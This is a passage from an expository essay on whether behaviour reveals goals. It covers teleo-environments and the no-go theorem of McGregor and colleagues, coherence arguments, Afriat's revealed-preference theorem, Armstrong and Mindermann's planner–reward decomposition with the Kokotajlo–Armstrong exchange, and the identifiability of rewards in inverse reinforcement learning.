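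To prove the first half, McGregor and colleagues construct an environment that sends the system random readings and gives it a fixed chance of success at every step, as long as the system does exactly what the given policy prescribes. After one wrong action, the system can no longer succeed.

Suppose a test of a thermostat lasts three steps, each with a 1/2 chance of success. If the environment draws the outcome of each step after the thermostat acts, a thermostat that always complies fails only if all three draws fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 1/8 = 7/8. One that deviates at step two can succeed only at step one, so its probability is 1/2. In the papers, however, the environment produces its signal as the system acts, so a wrong action removes the chance of success only at later steps.

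| Deviation | Chance if success follows the action | Chance if both happen at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| At step three | 3/4 | 7/8 |
| At step two | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| At step one | 0 | 1/2 |

With simultaneous signals, deviating at the last step does not reduce the chance of success, so a three-step test would not make the policy uniquely optimal. The environment in the proof has no last step and offers a 3/4 chance of success at every step. A system that always complies therefore succeeds with probability 1, while any system that might deviate has some chance of never succeeding.

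The environment must also keep every reading possible. If a reading could never occur, a system could respond to it differently and do just as well. The environment must never guarantee success either, because what the system did afterwards would then make no difference.

The second half of the theorem follows from averaging. Suppose a thermostat tosses a fair coin at the first step to decide whether to heat or idle, and is deterministic after that. Its chance of success is the average of the chances it would have if it always heated at that step and if it always idled. If those chances are 0.8 and 0.6, tossing the coin gives 0.7, so always heating is better. If they are equal, all three policies do equally well. Tossing the coin is therefore never the only best policy.

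### A "no-go theorem" for detecting agents

The behaviour of a stone, a stuck heater or a chess computer is optimal for some goal, provided we describe the system as a deterministic policy. McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" because it means we cannot tell whether a system is an agent by checking that its behaviour is optimal for some goal.

They present this as a challenge to the agent-or-device comparison of Orseau and colleagues. The challenge does not refute that method, which considers a limited class of goals and gives each one a weight. But it does show that the method can tell agents from devices only because of those limits and weights. Without them, some goal fits every deterministic system, even when we know the system's whole policy.

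The theorem doesn't show that the goal is useful. The test environment contains a complete copy of the policy, as do the goals that Kosoy's measure excludes. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is far more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that it will rarely, if ever, be useful to explain a real agent by saying that it believes it must act exactly as it does.

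The paper compares the theorem with older results in decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, the person ranks the gambles by the expected value of some utility function, which is unique except for its zero point and unit. Teleo-environments are far less constrained. The same thermostat may be uniquely optimal both for the artificial test and for a realistic room with a comfortable temperature, and no rescaling turns one into the other.

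Under this framework, we can also ascribe a belief to a system without knowing how the system represents it, or whether it does. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, someone believes that a jar holds seven biscuits but not that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, although the two statements describe the same situation. These beliefs are indistinguishable in the framework, because the only test is whether the behaviour fits the facts believed.

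### Acting as if success has not happened yet

If we credit a system with beliefs, we also have to say how they change as new readings arrive. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any number of steps the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that teleo-environment. The update, which they call *value-laden filtering*, follows Bayes' rule. It conditions on the system's actions and readings, and also on success not having occurred yet, even though the system can't see the success signal and may already have succeeded.

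A lost hiker who has sent an emergency message but doesn't know whether it arrived has reason to think this way. If it arrived, rescuers will come whatever she does next. Her next decision matters only if it didn't, so she should plan for that case even if it is unlikely.

In an example from the overview paper, a system succeeds at the first step with probability 0.9 and enters situation X. Otherwise it fails and enters situation Y. Action A then brings success in X and action B brings success in Y, but the system cannot tell the two situations apart. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives X a probability of 0.9, which makes A look better. But A succeeds only in X, where the system has already succeeded once, so the overall chance of at least one success is 0.9 with A and 1 with B.

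We can avoid the peculiarity by describing the goal differently. If we alter the teleo-environment so that success can happen only once, every policy keeps the same overall chance of success, and ordinary updating gives the right answer. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, so we can't tell from the behaviour which kind of updating to ascribe.

### A driver with no memory

These results assume that any policy is available to the system. McGregor and colleagues show what can go wrong when memory is limited, using a version of the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from game theory. A motorway has endless identical exits, and the driver wants to leave at the second one but cannot remember having passed any, so must use the same rule at every exit. A driver who continues with probability p at each exit succeeds with probability p(1 − p). This is zero if the driver always continues or always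 exits, and highest at p = 1/2, where it is 1/4.

For drivers without memory, the uniquely optimal policy is to toss a coin, so the theorem's link between unique optimality and determinism fails. The averaging argument no longer applies because the coin-tosser is a mixture that includes a driver who continues at the first exit and leaves at the second, which requires memory.

The rule for updating beliefs fails too. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the updated teleo-environment requires leaving at the next one, but the coin-tosser does so only half the time. A memoryless driver who takes each exit with probability 0.99 would rarely get past the first, but from that point would do much better than the coin-tosser. We therefore cannot treat the coin-tosser as acting optimally on the updated beliefs. McGregor and colleagues also construct a case in which the best policy under a memory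 limit is deterministic and the updating still fails, so the failure does not depend on randomness.

They suspect that studying such limits will eventually show which ascriptions are better than others. However, memory limits alone cannot exclude the trivial goal, because a policy that is better than all others for some goal is also better than all others in any smaller class that includes it. The thermostat, for example, remains uniquely optimal for its artificial test even among devices with equally little memory.

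### Reading beliefs into internal states

Looking inside the system might narrow the choice. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, define an *interpretation map*, which assigns a belief to each internal state of a machine. A belief here is a probability distribution over something hidden from the machine. The interpretation is *consistent* if the beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires whenever an input moves the machine to a new state.

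One example is a machine that watches coin tosses and stores only d, the number of heads minus the number of tails. Suppose we interpret it as trying to find out whether the coin lands heads two-thirds or one-third of the time, starting from even odds. We then read state d as odds of 2^d to 1 in favour of the coin that favours heads. Each head doubles the odds and each tail halves them, as Bayes' rule requires. But if we choose three-quarters and one-quarter instead, reading d as odds of 3^d to 1 is just as consistent with Bayes' rule, so the machine's dynamics do not favour either interpretation.

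Virgo and colleagues note that every machine has a trivial interpretation, under which nothing is unknown. A machine with finitely many states can have a non-trivial interpretation only if some changes of state are impossible. This excludes a machine so noisy that any state can follow any other, whatever the input. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects these interpretations with the internal model principle from control theory, which explains how an integrator cancels a constant draught.

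Biehl and Virgo (2022) add goals in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent receives readings and rewards that depend on a state it cannot see. Here, too, the machine never observes the rewards. A consistent interpretation requires the machine's beliefs to follow Bayes' rule and its output in each of its states to be the best action given the belief we assign to that state.

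Biehl and Virgo take their worked example from the control theorist Edward Sondik. The machine stores a number m between 0 and 1, which we interpret as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. It takes action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. At m = 0 it takes action 1, which in the ascribed model leaves the two hidden states equally likely. Suppose the next reading is one that state 2 produces three times as often as state 1 does. Bayes' rule then gives state 1 a probability of 1/4, and the machine does move to m = 0.25. Biehl and Virgo list the payoffs as rewards, although the machine's choices are optimal only if the payoffs are costs.

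This test is stricter than the one for teleo-environments, because the internal states have to fit as well as the behaviour, but every deterministic machine still passes it. We can interpret the machine as always certain that the hidden state of the world matches its own internal state, and as rewarded for whatever output it gives in that state. Its beliefs then update correctly, because each input changes the state of the imagined world in the same way that it changes the machine's. Examining a system's internal states therefore does not rule out the goal of doing whatever the system does.

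### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Similar arguments, called *coherence arguments*, have been important in debates about advanced AI. They are meant to show that a competent agent must act as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each improvement. If they start with juice, they will pay to swap it for coffee, then for tea, then for juice again, ending up with the same drink and three pennies less. They will do this as often as we offer the swaps. According to the argument, an agent that avoids such losses must have preferences that a utility function can express.

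In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah replies that having a utility function in this sense rules out no behaviour. We can always choose a utility function that depends on whole histories and assigns 1 to whatever the system would do next and 0 to anything else. A robot that constantly twitches then maximises utility, though few people would call it goal-directed. The person buying drinks may also be maximising utility, if they enjoy the swaps.

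*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but holds that it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues that pressure towards coherence can make goal-directed behaviour more likely without ruling out other behaviour. This claim is compatible with Shah's point, but it needs evidence about how AI systems develop, which the mathematics of utility functions cannot provide.

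The main reply is to restrict the goals we allow. If utility can depend only on which drink the person ends up with and how much money is left, paying three pennies to get the original drink back can never be optimal. Shah objects that an AI system need not have a utility function over snapshots of the world, and that such functions cannot express everything we care about. Whether someone has kept a promise, for instance, depends on what they said earlier. So any restriction excludes some reasonable goals along with the trivial ones, and we need a reason for choosing one restriction over another.

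### What a shopper's choices can rule out

Economists have studied one such restriction in detail, under the name *revealed preference*. They assume that a buyer's utility depends only on the quantities bought, and that more is always better. Suppose a shopping program always buys two units of the more expensive of two goods and one unit of the cheaper.

| Prices of the two goods | Quantities bought | Cost | Cost of the other purchase |
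|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 5 | 4 |

On the first occasion, the program could have bought the other combination and had money left over for a little more of both goods. So if it was maximising a utility function in which more is always better, it must strictly prefer 1 and 2 units to 2 and 1. By the same reasoning, the second purchase implies that it must strictly prefer 2 and 1 units to 1 and 2. No such utility function can fit both purchases. The program is deterministic, so it is still uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment, but two observations have ruled out every goal of this kind.

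Afriat's theorem, published by the economist Sydney Afriat in 1967, says when a finite list of purchases escapes this kind of contradiction. Let p_t be the prices on occasion t, all above zero, and x_t the quantities bought, so that p_t · x_t is the amount spent. The following three statements are equivalent:

1. Some utility function that always prefers more fits every purchase, meaning that each x_t is at least as good as anything that cost no more at the time.
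2. The purchases contain no cycle in which the buyer could each time have afforded the next purchase in the cycle instead, and at least once with money left over.
3. There are numbers u_t, and positive numbers λ_t, such that for every pair of occasions s and t,

**u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t · (p_t · x_s − p_t · x_t).**

We can think of u_t as the utility of the purchase on occasion t and λ_t as the value of an extra unit of money. For the shopping program, the inequalities require u_2 ≤ u_1 − λ_1 and u_1 ≤ u_2 − λ_2. Adding them gives λ_1 + λ_2 ≤ 0, which is impossible because both numbers are positive.

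The theorem also implies that if any such utility function fits, a continuous and concave one fits too. Concavity means roughly that the buyer likes variety, so a finite list of purchases can't show that a buyer who passes the test dislikes variety. Many utility functions usually fit, so passing the test does not identify a single goal.

The test needs the assumption that more is better, because without it any list of purchases fits a buyer who is indifferent between all combinations, just as every policy is optimal when success is impossible. The purchases must also include situations that could reveal a contradiction. If prices never change and only the budget grows, a buyer who always spends the whole budget cannot fail the test, because each later purchase was too expensive on the earlier occasions.

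Restricting the goals is still not enough if we can ascribe any beliefs we like. We could say that the shopping program takes a high price as a sign of quality and buys more of whatever it believes is better. Its purchases are then consistent with wanting more of everything, once we adjust for the quality it expects. Similarly, we could say that every heater's goal is a room at 21 degrees, and that a heater stuck on believes the room will reach 21 only if it never stops heating. The proof works just as well if the success signal is the room reaching 21 degrees. Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoids this problem by assuming that the environment is known, and the economic test avoids it by assuming that buyers know what the goods are worth to them.

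## The view that behaviour cannot separate the goal from the planner

When economists infer a shopper's preferences from purchases, they assume that the shopper chooses well. McGregor and colleagues similarly treat every system as an ideal agent and vary only its goal and beliefs. But people often fail to get what they want because they forget, misjudge or lose patience. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that if we don't already know how well a person pursues a goal, we can learn nothing about the goal from behaviour until we assume something about the planner, and that a preference for simple explanations is not enough.

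In this section, a planner is always the mathematical map from reward functions to policies, not a process inside the person.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Suppose an observer knows someone's complete policy π, which is deterministic. A planner p and a reward function R form a *decomposition* of π if p(R) = π. Someone with this planner and this goal would then behave exactly as the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the behaviour puts no restriction on the goal:

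**For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.**

To prove this, take the planner that responds to every reward function with π. It then responds to R with π as well.

This planner is absurd, since a person who had it would behave the same way whatever they wanted. But considering more sensible planners doesn't identify the goal either, unless we assume that some planners are more likely than others. Suppose the user of a heater could have one of four goals: a comfortable room, a hot one, a cold one, or one that is always uncomfortable. With two states and two actions there are four policies, so a planner can assign policies to the four goals in 4⁴ = 256 ways. For each goal, 64 of these planners assign it the policy we observed. If all planners and goals were equally likely to begin with, each goal still has a probability of one in four even once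 we know everything about the behaviour.

This also limits what anyone can do on the person's behalf. Suppose a helper has to choose once between heating and idling, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the person. Whichever the helper chooses, the other might have been worth 2 more. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other strategy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function for which the helper's loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

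### Five explanations of the same behaviour

Suppose a tenant controls a heater by hand. He turns it on when the room is cold and leaves it on when the room is warm. The obvious explanation is that he wants to be comfortable but forgets about the heater once he is warm. The table compares this *intended* decomposition, the one people would find reasonable, with four others.

| Decomposition | Planner | Rewards in a cold room | Rewards in a warm room | Actions with the highest reward |
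|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Takes the better action when cold, always heats when warm | Heat 1, idle 0 | Heat 0, idle 1 | Heat when cold, idle when warm |
| Indifferent | Always heats, whatever the reward | Heat 0, idle 0 | Heat 0, idle 0 | Anything |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest reward | Heat 1, idle 0 | Heat 1, idle 0 | Always heat |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Heat −1, idle 0 | Heat −1, idle 0 | Never heat |
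| Sign-reversed | Takes the worse action when cold, always heats when warm | Heat −1, idle 0 | Heat 0, idle −1 | Idle when cold, heat when warm |

The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy decompositions are *degenerate*, meaning that they reproduce the policy trivially and we can't learn from them what the tenant wants. The indifferent decomposition encodes the whole policy in the planner, and the other two encode it in the reward function.

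We get the sign-reversed decomposition from the intended one by negating every reward and using a planner that negates them again. In symbols, −p is the planner for which (−p)(R) = p(−R), so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

All five decompositions predict the same behaviour, but they have different implications for what would help the tenant. The last column shows what a device would do if it took over the heater and always chose the action with the highest reward. It would correct his forgetfulness if given the intended rewards, but with the sign-reversed ones it would leave him in the cold and heat the room only when it was already warm.

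### Occam's razor

When several explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this rule to decompositions of behaviour into a planner and a reward function, and measure simplicity by the Kolmogorov complexity of the two together.

Applying a planner to a reward function takes only a short program. So no decomposition can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy, or we could use it to write a shorter one. Short programs can also turn the policy into any of the degenerate decompositions. For the indifferent one, we add an instruction to ignore the reward. For the greedy one, we add a reward of 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and a rule that picks the action with the highest reward. For the anti-greedy one, we also negate that reward and pick the action with the lowest reward instead.

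The tenant's policy takes only two bits, so these additions would be longer than the policy. A real person's policy is far more complex. Suppose the shortest program for it takes a million bits, applying a planner takes 100, and building a degenerate decomposition from the policy takes 200. Every decomposition then takes at least 999,900 bits, while the degenerate ones take at most 1,000,200. The intended decomposition can therefore be at most 300 bits shorter than a degenerate one.

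The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the intended decomposition and every other decomposition takes billions of bits. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann consider four conversions, which turn any decomposition into one of the three degenerate ones or into its sign-reversed version. A language is *c-reasonable* if none of these conversions lengthens the shortest description by more than c bits. They call a language reasonable if it meets this condition for a c that seems intuitively low.

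Armstrong and Mindermann prove that in a c-reasonable language, every degenerate decomposition is at most c bits longer than the shortest decomposition, and every sign-reversed one differs in length from the original by at most c bits. They do not prove that c is small for ordinary programming languages, but it very likely is, since a simple loop can find the highest reward.

This does not yet show that Occam's razor favours the wrong decomposition. A difference of 300 bits is tiny compared with a million, but under the coding theorem's prior each extra bit halves the weight. If the intended decomposition were 300 bits shorter than the degenerate ones, it would get about 2³⁰⁰ times as much weight. The case against Occam's razor therefore also requires that the intended decomposition be longer than the degenerate ones.

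Counting computing time as well as length does not exclude the degenerate decompositions. The indifferent planner takes no longer to run than the policy. The greedy planner seems slower because it would have to run the policy once for each possible action to find which one is rewarded. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this by giving the planner the code of the reward function. The planner detects that the code simply rewards following a policy, and runs that policy once.

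### Is the intended decomposition longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but label it a conjecture. They explain that formally defining a "reasonable" decomposition would probably solve the whole problem, because we could then search for the decomposition that best fits the definition.

Their first argument is that human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A decomposition has to specify the size of this effect for each person and product, and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

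They also argue that knowing the policy does not settle what counts as irrational. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choice between certain gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A decomposition of behaviour into a goal and a planner would therefore contain information about the culture and history of the person who made it, as well as about the person it describes.

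People have tried to explain human rationality for thousands of years, but nobody has found a simple way to infer goals from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as evidence, but not proof, that no simple way exists.

### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that none of these arguments rules out what he called the *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*, which says that the intended decomposition is the simplest way to generate the policy. If it is true, the shortest way to write down the policy is p(R), where p is the intended planner and R is the intended reward function. Each degenerate decomposition also contains the policy, so it would be slightly longer than p(R), and a search for the shortest decomposition would find the intended one.

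Kokotajlo answers each argument in turn. The intended decomposition may be very complex, but it should be compared with the simplest way to generate the policy, which is also complex. It contains more information than the policy, but so does every way of generating the policy, including the shortest, since many different programs produce the same behaviour. Nobody has found the intended decomposition, but this does not show that it is long, just as physicists' failure to find a complete theory of the universe does not show that such a theory is long.

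He then argues that the same reasoning would count against Occam's razor in physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by laws L and initial conditions C, with L(C) = E. Here too there are degenerate alternatives, such as an initially empty universe with a single law stating that E happens, or initial conditions that are the whole of E with laws that do nothing. Both are at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation, because that explanation provides a short way to write down E. The true laws are also complicated and contain more information than E, and physicists have not found them yet. Yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

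Kokotajlo did not believe the hypothesis. He expected that better theories of the brain would explain behaviour in terms of many components, and that people would have to debate which components to count as goals. He argued only that Armstrong and Mindermann had not shown the hypothesis to be false.

### Armstrong's answers

Armstrong agreed that the claim about degenerate decompositions has much stronger formal support than the claim that the intended one is longer. He defended the second claim with an argument about biases. From the intended decomposition we can work out both how the tenant behaves and how much he loses in each state by not doing what is best for him. It must therefore be at least as long as the shortest program that produces both his policy and a full list of his biases. For a real person this list is long and complicated. The degenerate decompositions give trivial lists,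 in which the person either never makes a mistake or makes the same mistake at every step.

He compared the decompositions to two compressed files. One unpacks into a picture, and the other into the same picture plus a second, complicated one. The second file has to be larger unless there is a simple way to derive the second picture from the first.

Kokotajlo objected that this argument assumes its conclusion. If the shortest program for the policy already contains the intended planner and reward function, there is a simple way to derive the biases from that program. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but took people's failure to find a simple method as evidence against it.

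That evidence is weak, because a method can be short and still be impossible to carry out. If we knew a finite policy and the length of its shortest program, we could run all programs of that length side by side until one of them printed the policy. These instructions fit on a page, but following them would take far longer than the age of the universe. If the program found this way contained the intended planner and goal, a short method for finding them would exist, though nobody could carry it out. But Kokotajlo gave no positive reason to think that the shortest program has this form. If the shortest program describes neurons instead, specifying a planner and a goal would take extra bits.

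Armstrong's other main answer is that choosing a decomposition is different from predicting. Physicists with unlimited data and computing power could predict everything, which would solve their problem, but someone who could predict everything a person would ever do would still have to decide which part of the behaviour reflected the person's goal. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, for example if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. If the only law is that E happens, the answer is always that nothing would have changed, so physicists also need to separate laws from initial conditions.

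A commenter on their exchange noted a more important difference. The history of the universe contains countless examples of the laws of physics turning one state into the next, but a person's behaviour comes from a planner applied to only one reward function, which we never see. A physicist can also set up new initial conditions and observe the result. To test a planner this way, we would have to give the person a different goal and know what it was. Offering the tenant money to turn off the heater would not be enough, because his policy already includes how he responds to such offers.

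The sign-reversed decomposition is a problem even if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true. He argued that if Occam's razor could not reject a double negation, it would be useless everywhere, since we can rewrite any theory with two minus signs that cancel. But a physicist who adopts the rewritten theory still gets the right answers, while a device that adopts the reversed reward function will do the opposite of what the tenant wants. The two decompositions also differ in length by only a few bits, and which is shorter depends on the language. Many optimisation programs minimise a function by default, and in a language built around them, the planner that picks the action with the lowest reward may be the shorter one.

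The exchange therefore leaves open whether the intended decomposition into planner and goal is the shortest. It does show that if Occam's razor selects the right goal, it does so because of some fact about how people work, which nobody has yet established.

### The preference stance

Armstrong concludes that "this person has preferences R" is an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the world. He calls this way of interpreting a system the *preference stance*. It treats the system as having preferences without assuming that it pursues them rationally.

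Dennett takes the intentional stance to predict behaviour, while Armstrong takes the preference stance to learn what people want so that someone can help them get it. These purposes lead to different standards of success. Dennett's Brown and Jones sometimes make different bets about what Ella will do, so their winnings can count against an interpretation. But two decompositions of the same policy always lead to the same bets. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. The decompositions resemble those scales in making the same predictions, but they imply conflicting ways to help.

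Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outside observer presses a button marked X, and then switches to another. If the observer presses X again, the agent switches back. We could say that the agent always wants to press the first button, and that X works like coercive brain surgery. We could also say that it always wants to press the second, and that X frees it from an annoying obligation. Or we could say that X changes which button it enjoys pressing. We know the agent's entire algorithm, and all three descriptions fit it.

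People rarely notice that they are choosing an interpretation, because they interpret one another in much the same way. Armstrong suggests that our understanding of our own goals evolved together with our ability to predict other people, which is why thinking about what people want also helps us predict them. He compares this to explaining a storm by saying that Thor is angry, which seems simple to us because we already understand anger. But a program that simulated an angry person would be far longer than one that applied the laws of electromagnetism. An AI without our capacity for empathy might therefore predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational and want to do everything they do, which in Armstrong's view would not be a mistake.

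This last claim is true if the only test of an interpretation is whether it predicts behaviour. Someone who thinks a goal must correspond to something in the brain could reply that the AI would be wrong about the brain, even if it correctly predicted everything the person does.

### Assuming a rational planner

One way to avoid the problem is to assume a particular planner and infer only the reward function. This is the usual approach in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning that infers reward functions from behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare it with similar methods that economists developed independently. Both fields often use the same kind of formula as MEG, in which an agent in state s chooses action a with probability proportional to e^(Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value of the action,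 including its later effects. Researchers call such an agent *Boltzmann-rational*.

With this assumption, mistakes are informative. If someone in a cold room turns on the heater 73 per cent of the time, heating must be worth about one unit more than idling, because log(0.73/0.27) is about 1. A deterministic thermostat heats every time, so we learn that it prefers heating but not by how much. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, find a similar contrast for agents that are still learning, such as someone discovering what films they like. If we know only that the learner's average loss shrinks to zero over time, we can at best infer which action is optimal. If the learner also becomes Boltzmann-rational, we can recover the values of the other actions, once we fix the sum of all the rewards.

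Even with a known planner, many reward functions fit. We can choose any number h(s) for each state and change the rewards to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. This is called *potential-based shaping*. Every bonus for reaching a state cancels out against the deduction on leaving it, so the change affects all policies equally and the best policy stays the same.

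Consider again the thermostat in a room that is always warm after heating and always cold after idling, with γ = 0.9. Let h be 0 for a cold room and 10 for a warm one.

| State and action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, heat | 1 | 10 |
| Cold, idle | 0 | 0 |
| Warm, heat | 0 | −1 |
| Warm, idle | 1 | −9 |

The thermostat's policy is still optimal for the shaped rewards, even though they seem to belong to an agent that likes heating in any room. This is because idling in a warm room brings a penalty of 9 but makes a reward of 10 possible at the next step. In a house so draughty that the room is always cold at the next step, whatever the thermostat does, idling in a warm room is optimal under the original rewards, but heating is optimal under the shaped ones.

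We cannot determine which rewards are right by collecting more data from the same house. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states this as a theorem that holds however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, and adds that behaviour also does not determine the rewards for situations the agent never encounters.

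Rawat and Rust describe several ways to narrow the choice. Economists often assume that they know the reward for one action in each state, for example that someone who stops reading a serial gets nothing from it afterwards. If the assumption is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly but may give wrong predictions when conditions change. Observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments can also determine the rewards, up to a constant. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers rewards that can vary over time and chooses the simplest that fit, meaning those that seldom change or that combine only a few features. Occam's razor is easier to apply here because the planner is already fixed.

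Observing behaviour in more environments does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Even if we watched the tenant in a hundred houses, for each house there would still be a planner that made his behaviour fit any goal we liked.

### When the assumed planner is wrong

The assumption that the planner is rational can work well in practice. Rawat and Rust report that researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. People usually know how to reach their destination, so their choices are good evidence of what they want from a route.

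However, the data cannot confirm that the agent is Boltzmann-rational. Rawat and Rust point out that if we set the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability, a Boltzmann-rational agent with these rewards behaves exactly as observed. This is a version of the greedy decomposition, with rewards for doing whatever the agent does. The assumption can therefore always be made to fit the data perfectly, even when it is false. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) likewise notes that when the model of behaviour is wrong, the inferred reward is still well defined but need not be the agent's own.

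Some wrong assumptions about the planner do more harm than others. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that under Boltzmann rationality, only the product of the rewards and the agent's consistency affects behaviour. If we assume an agent is half as consistent as it is, we infer rewards that are twice as large, which does no harm if we only want to know what the agent prefers. Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly which errors the standard models can tolerate in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier results of this kind in *Supervised Reward Inference*. Assuming Boltzmann rationality leads to the right optimal policies only if the agent takes the best actions most often, so it fails for someone like the tenant, who makes the same mistake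 every time. When actions are continuous, even tiny errors in the assumed planner can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

An agent can also look irrational because the observer lacks information. For example, a doctor may act on a symptom that nobody entered in the patient's record. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) calculate the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's actions optimal. This can show where information may be missing, but finding a small change does not prove that the doctor made no mistake.

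Some recent methods replace the fixed planner with a weaker assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires only an upper limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the optimum. Each limit excludes some reward functions, and with enough varied examples the remaining ones can be enough to identify the best behaviour, even if nobody came close to it. But someone has to supply the limits, and one that is too strict can exclude the true reward. No limit excludes a reward that is the same for every action, because all behaviour is optimal for it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses an agent's choices in several environments to estimate both its utility and how much it weighs the effort of attention against that utility. The method yields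 a set of possible answers, and it can infer part of the planner from behaviour only because it assumes that the agent balances the two optimally.

In some cases it is safer to fix the goal and infer the rest. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumes they want to win the game. The researchers could then use the players' choices of where to serve to infer the players' beliefs about their chances.

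### Adding normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely or what counts as rational. We cannot derive these assumptions from behaviour. They argue that people must already share many of them, since people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

People disagree about how many assumptions we would need to separate the goal from the planner. A commenter on Armstrong's post described picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He thought this one observation was enough to reject the reversed goal and several others. Armstrong replied that each such test still leaves many wrong reward functions that are simpler than the right one, and that adding enough tests amounts to writing the right one by hand. The observation also excludes the reversed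 goal only if we assume that the man did not want to be stabbed. Nearly everyone shares that assumption, but it does not help us decide whether someone who buys expensive chocolate enjoys it or has fallen for a sales trick, and people's judgements differ on questions like this.

A general rule could replace many separate assumptions. A commenter on Armstrong's *reward learning summary* suggested giving more weight to planners that would earn high rewards for a randomly chosen goal, reasoning that evolution favours effective planners. This would count against the indifferent and anti-greedy planners. However, it would give the most weight to a fully rational planner, and so favour the conclusion that the tenant wants the heater on in a warm room.

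We could also look at how the person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win the money and have calculated that her cards are probably better, or she may want to please Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are better. If we could read her algorithm, we could see whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above a half or below it. But we would have to know that the variable we take to be her estimated chance of winning really represents it, and the variables in a brain are not labelled.

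Schwarzer and colleagues train a neural network on people's or robots' behaviour together with the true rewards, and the network then infers the rewards behind new behaviour. It needs no explicit model of the planner, and in simulated robotics tasks it can learn from demonstrations that are far from optimal. The training data provide the examples that were missing in the comparison with physics, of planners applied to different known goals. The method requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training examples, and someone has to provide the true rewards. An experimenter can set the rewards for a simulated robot, but for a person we would have to assume that what they say they want, or someone else's judgement of it, is correct.

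## Whether an as-if goal explains anything

According to Armstrong, someone could know everything a person would ever do and still have to choose which goal to ascribe to them. Some economists and philosophers do not consider this a problem, because they require only that an ascribed goal predict what the system does. Others hold that a goal explains behaviour only if it describes something real in the system. The two sides can agree on every prediction, so successful predictions alone will not settle the dispute.

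In this section, a planner is a process inside a system that compares possible actions.

### Leaves that seek the sun

In his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics", the economist Milton Friedman argued that we should judge a hypothesis by its predictions, whether or not its assumptions are realistic. Critics had objected that managers do not make the calculations of marginal cost and marginal revenue that models of profit-maximising firms assume. A later book about the essay, with the same title, describes it as the most cited and most controversial work on method in twentieth-century economics.

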